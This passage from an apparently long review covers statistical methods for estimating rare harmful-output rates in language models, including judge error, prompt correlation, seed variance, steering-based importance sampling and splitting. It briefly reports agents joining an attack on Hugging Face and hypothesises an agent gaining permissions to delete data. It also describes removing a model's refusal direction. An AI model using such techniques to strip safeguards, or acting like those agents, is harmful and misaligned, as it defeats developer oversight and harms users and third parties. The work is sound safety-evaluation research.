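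Human reviewers also make mistakes. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers rechecked 84 responses on which the judge and the first human labeler had disagreed. They saw neither verdict, and they changed the human label in 18 cases. Those were the hard cases, so the overall human error rate is probably much lower. But if reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the 1,000 false flags in the running example, they would add ten failures to the 90 real ones.

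#### How far false positives could explain the repeated-sampling result

With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the judge would flag about 63% of queries in the repeated-sampling experiment even if no response were harmful. Angell and colleagues report neither a false-positive rate for their judge nor a human check of the flagged responses. A rate of 1.35 in 10,000 would produce the whole 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Olmo result implies that the judge's false-positive rate on Olmo's answers is at most about a seventh of that, but a judge's error rate can differ between models.

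This judge may flag many harmless responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that the same StrongREJECT judge had flagged. The labelers rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 22% of the flags were correct. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but it also reports that the number of responses falls as the harm rating rises, which fits the counts.) The 22% can't be applied directly to Angell and colleagues' experiment, because most of these responses came from jailbreak attacks, which can distort a model's output, and because the threshold for a flag was lower than theirs.

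*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports in its abstract that judges often perform close to chance. That result describes how other judges did on responses that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, so it doesn't measure the false-positive rate on ordinary rollouts.

A smaller experiment by Angell and colleagues suggests that many of their flags are real. They sampled 100 responses to each of 100 queries in their original wording, and the judge flagged at least one response for 11% of the queries with Llama and 17% with Qwen2.5-7B. False positives spread evenly at a rate of 1.35 in 10,000 responses would have produced a flag for only about 1.3% of the queries. The judge might still err repeatedly on certain queries, and evenly spread errors could account for many of the queries with one or two flags in 10,000 responses. Reading one flagged response for each of the roughly 230 affected Llama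 queries would resolve much of the doubt.

### Related prompts

Responses to the same prompt, or to prompts built from one template, tend to fail together. The design effect is the factor by which this grouping increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of equal size $m$, it is

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the intra-class correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes the formula from Kish's 1965 work on surveys. As Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, groups of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 1,000 such prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones.

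When the groups are repeated responses to one prompt and failures are rare, $\rho$ is very nearly the probability that the model will fail again on a prompt where it has failed once. It is 1 for a model that fails every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, and 0 for a model with the same small probability of failing on every prompt. If 1% of prompts cause all the failures and the model fails on each of them 1% of the time, the overall rate is again 1 in 10,000, but $\rho$ is about 0.01.

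A correlation that low can still double the number of rollouts needed. With 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, the design effect is 2, so a million rollouts give about as much information as 500,000 that each use a different prompt. A test with no failures is also weaker evidence that failures are rare. A test of 10,000 rollouts has a 37% chance of producing no failures if every prompt is different, and a 53% chance with 100 responses to each of 100 prompts. Kaur recommends calculating intervals with a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure probability vary between prompts, because dividing the sample size by the design effect is only an approximation.

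#### When to add prompts and when to resample them

With $K$ prompts and $m$ responses to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{Km}.$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two components data variance and prediction variance. Drawing more responses to the same prompts reduces only the prediction variance. In the example with $\rho = 0.01$, a test with 313 prompts has a relative error of at least 56%, no matter how many responses the tester draws.

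A tester who wants a deployment rate and has plenty of realistic prompts should therefore use a new one for every rollout. If a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as a rollout, the most efficient number of rollouts per prompt is $\sqrt{c(1-\rho)/\rho}$. When a prompt costs 100 times as much as a rollout, this is about 100 rollouts per prompt if $\rho$ is 0.01 and 30 if it is 0.1. Resampling is also the right choice for measuring the rate on one particular prompt, such as a jailbreak that an attacker can send repeatedly.

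Testers should state in published results whether they counted prompts or responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful output in four cases among 328 prompts, with five responses per prompt. The exact 95% interval for the share of affected prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. It could be anywhere from four to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

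Judge errors and grouping can also occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, accounts for both by resampling whole papers 10,000 times and redrawing the judge's error rates each time. The same method would work for failure rates by resampling prompts or templates instead of papers, but it still requires good estimates of the judge's errors.

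#### Rewritten queries

Differences in wording create the same kind of problem. When Angell and colleagues tested rewritten queries on Phi-4, the estimate for a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewrite.

On the 100-query subset, Angell and colleagues also drew 100 ordinary responses to each original query and 100 to its worst rewrite. From the original queries to the rewrites, the share with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

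Part of the increase comes from picking the worst of 25 rewrites, and some rewrites also soften the request. In one original prompt, the user asks how to confront a neighbor and "beat him up" without getting caught. The rewrite mentions only confronting him physically and avoiding detection, so a model might reasonably answer it more readily.

Even so, resampling only one wording can be misleading. Llama's estimated failure rate is about 1 in 8 million on the original question about xenophobic attitudes but 28% on one of its 25 rewrites, which is enough to put the average over all the rewrites at 1.1% or more. If these estimates are right, 10,000 responses to the original wording would almost certainly contain no failures, while a set of 25 responses, one to each rewrite, would have at least a 28% chance of containing one.

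*Brittlebench* (2026) separates the variance of benchmark scores into parts due to the item, the wording and the run. A safety test could do the same by treating each request as a group of wordings, but it would need wordings that real users are likely to choose.

#### Agents that fail together

Runs can fail together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. When agents can exchange messages or reuse each other's work, the group is closer to one observation than to hundreds. Kaur applies the same rule to human testers. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each a response to the last, has run one trial, and a second trial begins only when the expert starts again with nothing carried over.

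### Variation between training runs

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and the seed is the number that fixes them. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models, possibly with different failure rates. This variation matters for a claim about a training method, because the next model trained that way will come from a new run, but a developer who only wants to know whether one finished model is safe can ignore it.

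For $S$ trained models, each tested on its own $K$ prompts with $m$ rollouts per prompt, the variance of the average failure rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{SK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}}{SKm}.$$

With one trained model, $S = 1$, and adding prompts or rollouts does not change the first term. Suppose a method produces models whose failure rates average 1 in 10,000 across seeds, with a standard deviation of half that. A million rollouts from one model, each on a new prompt, measure that model's rate with a relative error of 10%. As an estimate of the method's average, the same result has a relative error of 51%, which the tester could not detect from that model's data. Spreading the million rollouts over ten trained models lowers the error to 19%.

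Few studies have measured how much training seeds affect safety, and their results disagree. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They tested the fine-tuned models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Random sampling of the responses may account for part of the gap, since repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also gave varying scores.

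In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. They trained 12 open models with two seeds each. The effect was statistically significant on both seeds for two models and on only one seed for three others. For example, the effect in Llama-3.1-70B was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second was significant. A study with one seed could therefore have found either a significant effect or a nonsignificant one. The seeds themselves may not have differed, since both numbers could be noisy measurements of the same effect.

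Seeds mattered much less in *DACE* (2026), which compares two safety training methods on three seeds each. On one set of adversarial prompts, the methods' average attack success rates differed by 12.83 percentage points, while the standard deviations across seeds were 0.70 and 1.55 points. Three seeds are plenty for a gap that large. On a test of whether the models still answer harmless questions, the methods differed by only 0.03 points, far less than the variation between seeds, and *DACE* rightly treats this difference as noise.

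*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for three training recipes and finds differences of up to 2.3 percentage points in the rate of harmful responses. It doesn't report relative deviations, on the grounds that they exaggerate small differences when rates are near zero. This is sensible for a small benchmark, but for a rare failure in a widely used model, the relative difference is what matters. If one seed gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 5,000, the gap is 0.01 percentage points, but the second model will produce twice as many failures.

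Repeating only fine-tuning, the last stage of training, takes much less compute than repeating pretraining, but it may not be enough. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a 2026 result in which models that differed only in their final pretraining data refused differently after identical post-training. It also cites a 2021 study of BERT, an older type of language model, in which new fine-tuning seeds caused more disagreement than new pretraining seeds, but that study looked at ordinary task predictions rather than harmful behavior.

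None of these seed comparisons measured a failure rate near 1 in 10,000, so the 50% variation assumed above is only an illustration. With that much variation, a researcher would need about ten trained models per method to detect a halving of the failure rate with 80% power, even with unlimited rollouts from each model. Published comparisons can use far fewer. *HARC* (2026), for example, introduces a new safety-training method and reports three seeds for it and one for each competing method.

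## How can a rare failure be measured with fewer samples?

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about a million ordinary rollouts, nearly all of them harmless. Several methods published in 2026 aim to reduce that number. They estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed prompt leads to a failure, whereas Wu and Hilton's methods search over inputs. With the fixed-prompt methods, a developer who wants the failure rate in deployment still has to average over many prompts, and the variation between prompts and between training seeds is no smaller.

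### Importance sampling

One way to see more failures is to sample from an altered model that fails often, called the proposal model, and then correct for the alteration. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model (the target) gives output $y$ to the prompt, and let $Q(y)$ be the same probability for the proposal model. With $h(y)=1$ for a failure, the elicitation probability is

$$p = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y).$$

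The ratio $w(y)=P(y)/Q(y)$ is the weight of an output. A tester draws $n$ rollouts from the proposal model, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by $n$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,h(y_i).$$

Both models assign a known probability to every token, so anyone who can run both can calculate the weights exactly. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal gives some probability to every failure that the target could produce. Its variance is

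$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[w^2 h\right] - p^2\right).$$

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split this variance into two parts. If the proposal model fails at rate $r$, then

$$\left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{p}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],$$

where $\chi^2$ is the variance of the weights among the proposal's failures, divided by the square of their mean. A good proposal therefore fails often and gives its failures similar weights.

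Suppose the target fails once in 10,000 rollouts, the proposal fails in 20% of them, and the proposal makes every possible failure 2,000 times more likely. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0005, and $\chi^2$ is zero. 500 rollouts will produce about 100 failures, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.0005 / 500$, or 1 in 10,000. The relative error is $\sqrt{0.8/100}$, about 9%. Naive sampling would need 1.25 million rollouts for the same precision, 2,500 times as many.

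An even better proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the target does. A single sample from it would give the exact failure rate. But each output's probability under that proposal is $P(y)h(y)/p$, so calculating the weights requires $p$, the rate we are trying to estimate.

Real proposals produce very unequal weights because each weight is a product with one factor per token. If the proposal is 5% more likely than the target to choose each token of a 100-token response, the response's weight is about 1/130. A response that the proposal favors slightly less may have a weight many times larger.

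Judge errors are also more damaging here. In the example, the proposal's harmless responses have an average weight of about 1.25, compared with 0.0005 for the real failures. If the judge wrongly flags one typical harmless response among the 500, it adds 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate. Only about 100 responses are flagged, so a reviewer can read them all, starting with those that have unusually large weights.

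### When the proposal misses some of the failures

Suppose the proposal never produces certain kinds of failure that make up 30% of the target's failure probability. For example, it might comply with a request directly but never in the form of a story. It still fails 20% of the time, and its failures still have equal weights, but each weight is now 0.00035. The estimate from 500 rollouts will be about 0.7 in 10,000, with a calculated relative error of 9% and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.58 to 0.82 in 10,000. The true rate of 1 in 10,000 is well outside this interval. With 50,000 rollouts, the interval would be ten times narrower but still centered on about 0.7 in 10,000.

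Giving the missing failures a tiny probability makes the estimate unbiased but doesn't help much. If the proposal produces them once in a million rollouts, each one has a weight of 30. In 500 rollouts there is a 99.95% chance of seeing none, which gives the same low estimate as before. In the remaining 0.05% of cases, the estimate jumps to about 6%, or 600 times the true rate. On average, these rare overestimates exactly balance the usual underestimates, but the true relative error is about 1,340%. That is worse than naive sampling, which would have a relative error of 447% with 500 rollouts.

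Effective sample size is the standard check on the weights. For a set of weighted samples it is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

A hundred failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one of them has 100 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size falls to about 4, because that one failure makes up about half of the estimate. When failures are a small share of the samples, the relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{ESS}}$, where ESS is the effective sample size of the failures. The same rule applies to naive sampling, where ESS is just the number of failures.

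A low effective sample size reliably indicates a problem, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. In the example with 30% of the failures missing, the effective sample size is 100, the same as for the perfect proposal. Yang and colleagues note that with their own method, too, failures that never appear in the sample can make the true variance arbitrarily large while the observed weights look stable. A tester can look for missing failures by comparing the estimate with one from naive sampling, on prompts where that is practical, or with one from a second proposal built in a different way. Neither check is conclusive for a very rare failure.

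Liu and colleagues produced an error of this kind with a small story-writing model. They set up a proposal to estimate how often a story would exceed a toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold so that milder stories also counted. Naive sampling gave a rate of 29 in 100,000, while samples from the old proposal gave 12 in 100,000, which is 58% too low. The test was harsh because the proposal had been set up for a narrower target, but definitions of harm change between evaluations.

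### Steering a model toward failure

Angell and colleagues make the proposal out of the target itself, by activation steering. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through the model, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference. After testing candidates from various layers on 64 further requests, they kept one difference, scaled to length 1, as the "refusal direction" $u$. During generation, they remove part of every activation $a$ along this direction:

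$$a' = a - \lambda\,(u \cdot a)\,u.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the model is unchanged, and at $\lambda = 1$ it has no refusal signal left along that direction. Stronger steering produces more harmful responses, but it also moves the proposal further from the target and makes the weights more uneven.

Two adjustments bring the proposal back toward the target. The first, mixing, draws each token from a blend of the steered model's probabilities and the target's, with a share $\alpha$ for the target. Every output the target can produce then remains possible, and no single token can raise an output's weight by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. This limit is weak over a whole response. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each token can at most double the weight, so ten tokens can raise it by a factor of about 1,000.

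The other adjustment, switching, has the steered model write the first few tokens and the target write the rest. After the switch, each token is sampled from the target itself, so the weight stops changing. This should work well when the opening words determine whether the model refuses. If the failure depends on something later in the response, the target will usually still avoid it.

Angell and colleagues choose the three remaining settings (the steering strength, the target's share of the mixture, and the switching point) with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique in rare-event simulation. They generate responses under many random settings, keep the harmful ones, and weight each by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the settings that generated it. They then pick the settings that give these responses the highest weighted average log-probability.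 They can score each new combination with one pass through the existing responses, without sampling more. They do this on 10% of the StrongREJECT queries and use the resulting proposal for every query.

The resulting estimates matched those from naive sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. According to Angell and colleagues, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. In tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), with 20 leading questions for each, the method was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

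This reduction in samples is much smaller than the 2,500-fold one in the worked example, partly because many of the queries had failure rates above 1 in 10,000, where less reduction is possible. The weights must also have been very unequal. Matching the accuracy of 10,000 naive samples is also a modest standard at a rate of 1 in 10,000, since the naive estimate has a relative error of about 100%.

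The comparison is weakest at the lowest rates. The reference values came from 10,000 naive samples per query, and the researchers left out queries that produced no failures in those samples. A query with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being left out. If it is kept, its reference value averages 1.6 in 10,000, so even a perfect method's estimates would appear too low on average. Below that rate, there are almost no reference values to check estimates against.

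This matters for the paraphrase experiment, where some estimates were far lower. Phi-4's estimate of 5 in a trillion for one question came from 500 weighted samples. It may be correct, or the proposal may have missed the most likely ways to fail. Qwen2.5-7B's estimate for the same question was zero, presumably because none of its sampled responses counted as harmful.

Steering requires access to the model's weights, so in practice only the developer could use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend steering to reasoning models and to conversations with several turns, but have tested neither. Even if the judge reads only the final answer, a sample's weight has to include every token of the reasoning before it. With thousands of reasoning tokens, keeping the sample weights close to equal would probably be much harder than in their experiments.

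### Training the proposal

Choosing the settings for a steered proposal requires some observed failures, which may never turn up if the rate is one in a billion. Iterative Unalignment, which Yang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, avoids this problem by training the proposal on a different signal. It also changes the model's weights through small added matrices (LoRA) instead of shifting its activations, which allows more complicated changes in behavior.

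The training signal is a surrogate, a quantity that rises smoothly as the failure becomes more likely and has a useful value even when no failure occurs. In the main experiments, the "failure" is that a chosen token $v$ appears somewhere in an output of $L$ tokens. The surrogate is the average log-probability of that token over all positions:

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log Q(v \mid y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1}).$$

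Raising $S$ alone would produce a model that repeats the token constantly, in ways the target never would. Training therefore also includes a penalty $R(y)$, the divergence between the proposal's and the target's next-token probabilities, summed over the positions in the output. (The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.) Each round of training draws 128 outputs from the current proposal and takes a step to increase the average of

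$$S(y) - \lambda R(y).$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ depends on the effective sample size. $\lambda$ rises when the observed weights become too unequal, which pulls the proposal back toward the target, and falls when they are more equal than necessary, which lets the failure become more common. The method uses the weights of all outputs until 10% of them contain the failure, and after that only the weights of the failures. Training stops after 300 rounds, and the tester then draws fresh samples for the estimate.

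An imperfect surrogate can still work if it covers every form of the failure, even if it also rewards behavior that isn't a failure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate that rewards any delete command would waste samples on agents without the permissions, but it would still cover the whole failure. A surrogate that recognizes only some ways of deleting data would be worse, because training would make the proposal rarely produce the others, and the penalty cannot restore them.

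#### Results on very rare tokens

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most were single-token events, because their true probabilities are easy to calculate. At each position in an ordinary rollout, the model's probabilities give the chance that the token appears there for the first time. Adding up these chances within each rollout and averaging over a million rollouts gave a reference value with a relative error of about 1%, even for events near 1 in a billion, but the same calculation isn't possible for harmful responses.

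For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, Iterative Unalignment was on average more than 800 times as fast as naive sampling, including the time to train the proposal. This held for GPT-2 outputs of 10, 30 and 50 tokens and at every plotted level of accuracy. With 10-token outputs, getting within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of attempts took about 230 seconds on one graphics processor. Naive sampling would have taken 402,000 seconds, or more than four and a half days.

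The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples after training, the 95th-percentile error on GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 15. With an error that size, about 19 in 20 estimates of a 1 in 100 million probability would fall between 1 in 1.5 billion and 1 in 7 million. Such estimates could show that a failure is much rarer than 1 in 10,000, but not whether a change to the model has halved its rate.

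Savings were much smaller for events that required three tokens, in either a fixed order or any order. Even for the rarest events of each type, with probabilities of a few in a million, the savings including training were 35-fold for fixed order and 11-fold for any order. For a fixed-order event near 1 in 10,000, Iterative Unalignment took more than twice as much compute as naive sampling, because training takes a fixed amount of compute and naive sampling at that rate needs only about 30,000 rollouts to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. The method is a poor choice for the running example unless the rollouts take a very large amount of compute compared with training.

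It is unclear how well these methods carry over to deception or sabotage. The surrogate for a single token is almost a definition of the event, but nobody has an equally good surrogate for a misleading answer. When Yang and colleagues reused a proposal trained for one token on events involving additional tokens, the error grew as the mismatch increased. The gains were also generally smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2, though they suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may be the reason.

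### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, another method from 2026, doesn't calculate weights. It measures how often a series of partly unsafe models fail and extends the trend to the original. Logits are the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The method blends the logits of the original model with those of a less safe version:

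$$\text{logits}(\alpha) = \alpha\,\text{logits}_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{logits}_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the unsafe one. In tests on Qwen 3 4B, where the unsafe model was a version with its refusal direction removed, the logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in $\alpha$ wherever the rate was below 50%.

The procedure starts near the original model, at $\alpha = 0.95$, and moves toward the unsafe one in steps of 0.05, with 10 rollouts at each step. It stops when the model complies in at least half of the rollouts. It then works back toward the original model, with up to 100 rollouts per step, until it reaches a step with no compliance. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the measured rates and uses the line to estimate the original model's rate, at $\alpha = 1$.

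Suppose the blended model complies 10% of the time at $\alpha = 0.7$ and 1% of the time at $\alpha = 0.8$. The rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so extending the line to the original model gives a rate of 1 in 10,000. A couple of hundred rollouts would replace many thousands, but the result is sensitive to noise. If the measured rate at 0.8 were 2% instead of 1%, the extrapolated rate would be 8 in 10,000. Using more points makes the fit steadier, but it can't correct for a trend that bends between those points and the original model.

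The reported saving of up to 30-fold refers to how well a method sorts prompts into two groups, not to how accurately it estimates the rate. The test used HarmBench prompts (harmful requests) with which Qwen never complied in 100 rollouts. Prompts in the first group had at least one compliant response in 100,000 rollouts, and those in the second had none. Each method was scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random prompt from the first group gets a higher estimate than a random prompt from the second.

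AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so a method that made every rate 100 times too high would score the same as a perfect one. The result suggests that Logit Path Extrapolation is useful for finding the prompts most likely to produce harmful behavior, for example when a tester needs to choose which prompts to sample heavily. It gives much weaker support for using the method to tell whether a rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

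Logit Path Extrapolation also outperformed importance sampling in this test, but the version of importance sampling used was weaker than Angell and colleagues' full method. It used the unsafe model directly as its proposal, without the mixing, switching and tuning that they use to control the importance weights.

A more basic objection is that the unsafe model may fail in different ways from the original. Say the original model complies directly once in 100,000 rollouts, and complies by writing a "fictional" example nine times in 100,000, while the unsafe model always complies directly. As the blend moves toward the unsafe model, direct compliance becomes common but the fictional kind does not, so extrapolating back to the original will probably give a rate of about 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is 10 in 100,000. Importance sampling has the same weakness in practice, but its estimate is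 correct on average if every failure remains possible. Extrapolation doesn't guarantee this, and the straight line it relies on has been observed in one pair of models.

### Splitting

Splitting generates text from the original model in stages, and at each stage copies the partial responses that look most likely to end in failure. It doesn't need an unsafe model. Physicists have used one version, Weighted Ensemble, in simulations since the 1990s. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models in October 2026.

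Suppose a tester starts 1,000 responses to one prompt, each with a weight of 1/1,000. After 20 tokens, 10 of them have begun to comply and 990 have begun to refuse. Assume each response that has begun to comply has a 1% chance of becoming a failure and the others have none. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, and finishing the 1,000 responses normally would give only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure.

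Weighted Ensemble instead splits the responses into two groups, compliant beginnings and refusals, and continues 500 responses from each. It copies the 10 compliant beginnings until there are 500, which share the original total weight of 0.01, so each has a weight of 0.00002. It draws 500 of the 990 refusals, which share the remaining weight of 0.99. The original model then finishes all 1,000 responses. About five of the compliant ones will become failures, so the estimated failure rate is about 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

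The estimate is unbiased because copying doesn't change the expected weight of any partial response. In a group with $n$ places and total weight $W$, the method fills each place by choosing a partial response with probability $w_i/W$, where $w_i$ is that response's weight. The response therefore gets $n w_i / W$ copies on average. Each copy has weight $W/n$, so the expected total weight of the copies is $w_i$. Since every continuation comes from the original model, the final weight of the failures equals the true failure rate on average, even if the tester chose the groups badly.

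The choice of groups does determine the precision. In the example, the relative error is about 56%, compared with 316% for naive sampling with 1,000 rollouts, so naive sampling would need roughly 30 times as many rollouts to match it. The error can't be much lower because all 500 copies come from about 10 original beginnings. If a failure came from the group of refusals, it would have a weight of 0.00198, as much as 99 failures from the other group, and the estimate would rise sharply. Splitting with poorly chosen groups can therefore be less precise than naive sampling.

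Liu and colleagues tried several ways of forming groups, including the obvious one of scoring the partial text with the judge. They preferred to group responses by the model's activations in the early stages and by the judge's score later, because the first few words are rarely enough to predict how a response will continue. This method requires no extra training but does require access to the activations.

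Weighted Ensemble showed a modest advantage over naive sampling. On one story prompt, a small model wrote a toxic continuation with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. The table gives Weighted Ensemble's efficiency relative to naive sampling, as the ratio of the samples each would need for the same precision.

| How the partial responses were grouped | Efficiency relative to naive sampling |
| --- | --- |
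| Activations (average over the response), then judge's score | 2.16 |
| Activations (last token, two layers), then judge's score | 2.02 |
| Activations (last token, one layer), then judge's score | 1.01 |
| Judge's score only | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.18 |

These estimates come from 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. For the best grouping, the average of the 40 estimates was within 4.2% of the reference value, but that is partly luck. The reference is based on about 13 failures in a million samples, so it has a relative error of 28%, and a single run with the best grouping had a relative error of about 160%. The groupings in the table were also selected from a larger set, which could make the best ones look better than they are.

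Liu and colleagues also tested three jailbreak prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. The failure rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, too high to count as rare. For the first two prompts, the average estimates were 14% and 16% too low, and the spread between runs was about the same as with naive sampling. For the third, the spread was less than half that of naive sampling, but there were only five runs. These results are consistent with the method having an advantage only when failures are rare, but there are too few of them to establish this.

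Weighted Ensemble's samples remain valid when the definition of failure changes. In the experiment with the lowered toxicity threshold, its best estimate was within about 1% of the reference, while the steered proposal's was 58% too low. A developer who revises a harm policy could rejudge the old samples without generating new ones.

Splitting depends on partial responses that show progress toward the failure. If a single unexpected token causes the failure, there may be no promising partial responses to copy. Yang and colleagues tried a related method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, on ten single-token events with probabilities between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. They guided the copying by looking two tokens ahead, but the method was slightly less efficient than naive sampling. After repeated copying, the remaining responses descended from only a few beginnings.

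### Revising outputs with a Markov chain

Dorman and colleagues use a Markov chain, a sequence of outputs in which each one is a revision of the last. The method cuts an output at a random position, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the revision by a rule that favors outputs with a higher score for the behavior of interest. They run chains that favor high scores to different degrees, then correct for this bias to estimate how the scores are distributed under the original model.

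Their own experiments measured properties such as the readability of children's stories. According to Yang and colleagues, the rarest scores have no independent reference values, so it is hard to check the estimates where accuracy matters most. They therefore tested the method on five single-token events with known probabilities, giving it 1.38 times as much compute as Iterative Unalignment.

| True probability | Markov chain estimate | Iterative Unalignment estimate |
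| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 135,000 | 1 in 134,000 |
| 1 in 560,000 | 0 | 1 in 410,000 |
| 1 in 8.5 million | 0 | 1 in 10.7 million |
| 1 in 69 million | 0 | 1 in 78 million |

The methods did equally well on the second event, but the Markov chain never produced any of the three rarer ones. The procedure included a standard check for whether the chains had converged, but chains can pass it without ever producing the event.

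The comparison may understate what the Markov chain can do. Yang and colleagues used the same preference strengths for every event, without tuning them, and the strengths seem to have been too weak. The most common token appeared in the chains less than twice as often as in ordinary rollouts, whereas Iterative Unalignment made it about a thousand times more common. With stronger preferences, the chains might have reached the rarer events. Even so, a chain that revises one output at a time is slow to find a failure that is very different from its current output.

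### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ most in what access they need and how they go wrong.

| Method | Access and setup | Events tested | Typical way of failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steered proposals | Model weights; harmful and harmless example requests; some failures to choose the settings | Harmful answers, sycophancy and hallucination, checked down to about 1 in 10,000 | Misses some kinds of failure and gives a low estimate with a narrow interval |
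| Iterative Unalignment | Model weights and training; a surrogate and a new training run for each event | Chosen tokens down to about 1 in a billion; a simple profanity classifier | Same as steering, especially if the surrogate covers only part of the failure |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Logits from the model and a less safe version | Harmful requests to one model, sorted into two groups | The trend bends, or the unsafe model fails differently |
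| Weighted Ensemble | Activations and the ability to continue partial responses; no training | Toxic stories near 1 in 80,000; jailbreaks above 1 in 1,000 | Uninformative groups give noisy estimates, often zero |
| Markov chain | The ability to rewrite endings, and a score for outputs | Readability and other scores; five tokens in the comparison above | Never reaches the failure and estimates zero |

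A developer testing its own model for harmful answers that occur at a rate of around 1 in 10,000 could reasonably start with steering, which has been tested on that kind of failure. Weighted Ensemble is a useful second method because it doesn't miss the same failures as the steered model. If the failure rate is likely to be below 1 in a million and a good surrogate exists, Iterative Unalignment has the best evidence so far.

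The reported savings are a poor guide to which method is best because they measure different things. The 10- to 20-fold saving for steering is in samples, while the 800-fold saving for Iterative Unalignment is in computing time, including training. The 30-fold saving for Logit Path Extrapolation is in the rollouts needed to sort prompts equally well. The twofold saving for Weighted Ensemble is a ratio of variances on a single prompt.

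The savings also depend heavily on how rare the event is. To estimate the rate within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts, naive sampling needs about 30,000 rollouts when the rate is 1 in 10,000 and 300 million when it is 1 in 100 million. A method that needed 1,000 samples in both cases would have a 30-fold saving at the first rate and a 300,000-fold saving at the second, only because naive sampling needs more rollouts for the rarer event.

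Methods tested on the same prompt can rank differently than their published results suggest. Liu and colleagues ran the steering method on the same toxic-story prompt as Weighted Ensemble, with the same number of samples. They don't report its efficiency relative to naive sampling, but the spread of its estimates implies about 0.6, which makes it less precise than naive sampling on that prompt. Angell and colleagues had found a 10- to 20-fold advantage for steering on harmful requests. The new test doesn't refute that result, because it used a tiny model and a different event, and was run by the developers of a rival method. But a saving on one kind of failure may not carry over to another, so a tester should first try the method on prompts where failures are common enough for naive sampling to check the answer.

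## What can be estimated when sampling never produces the failure?

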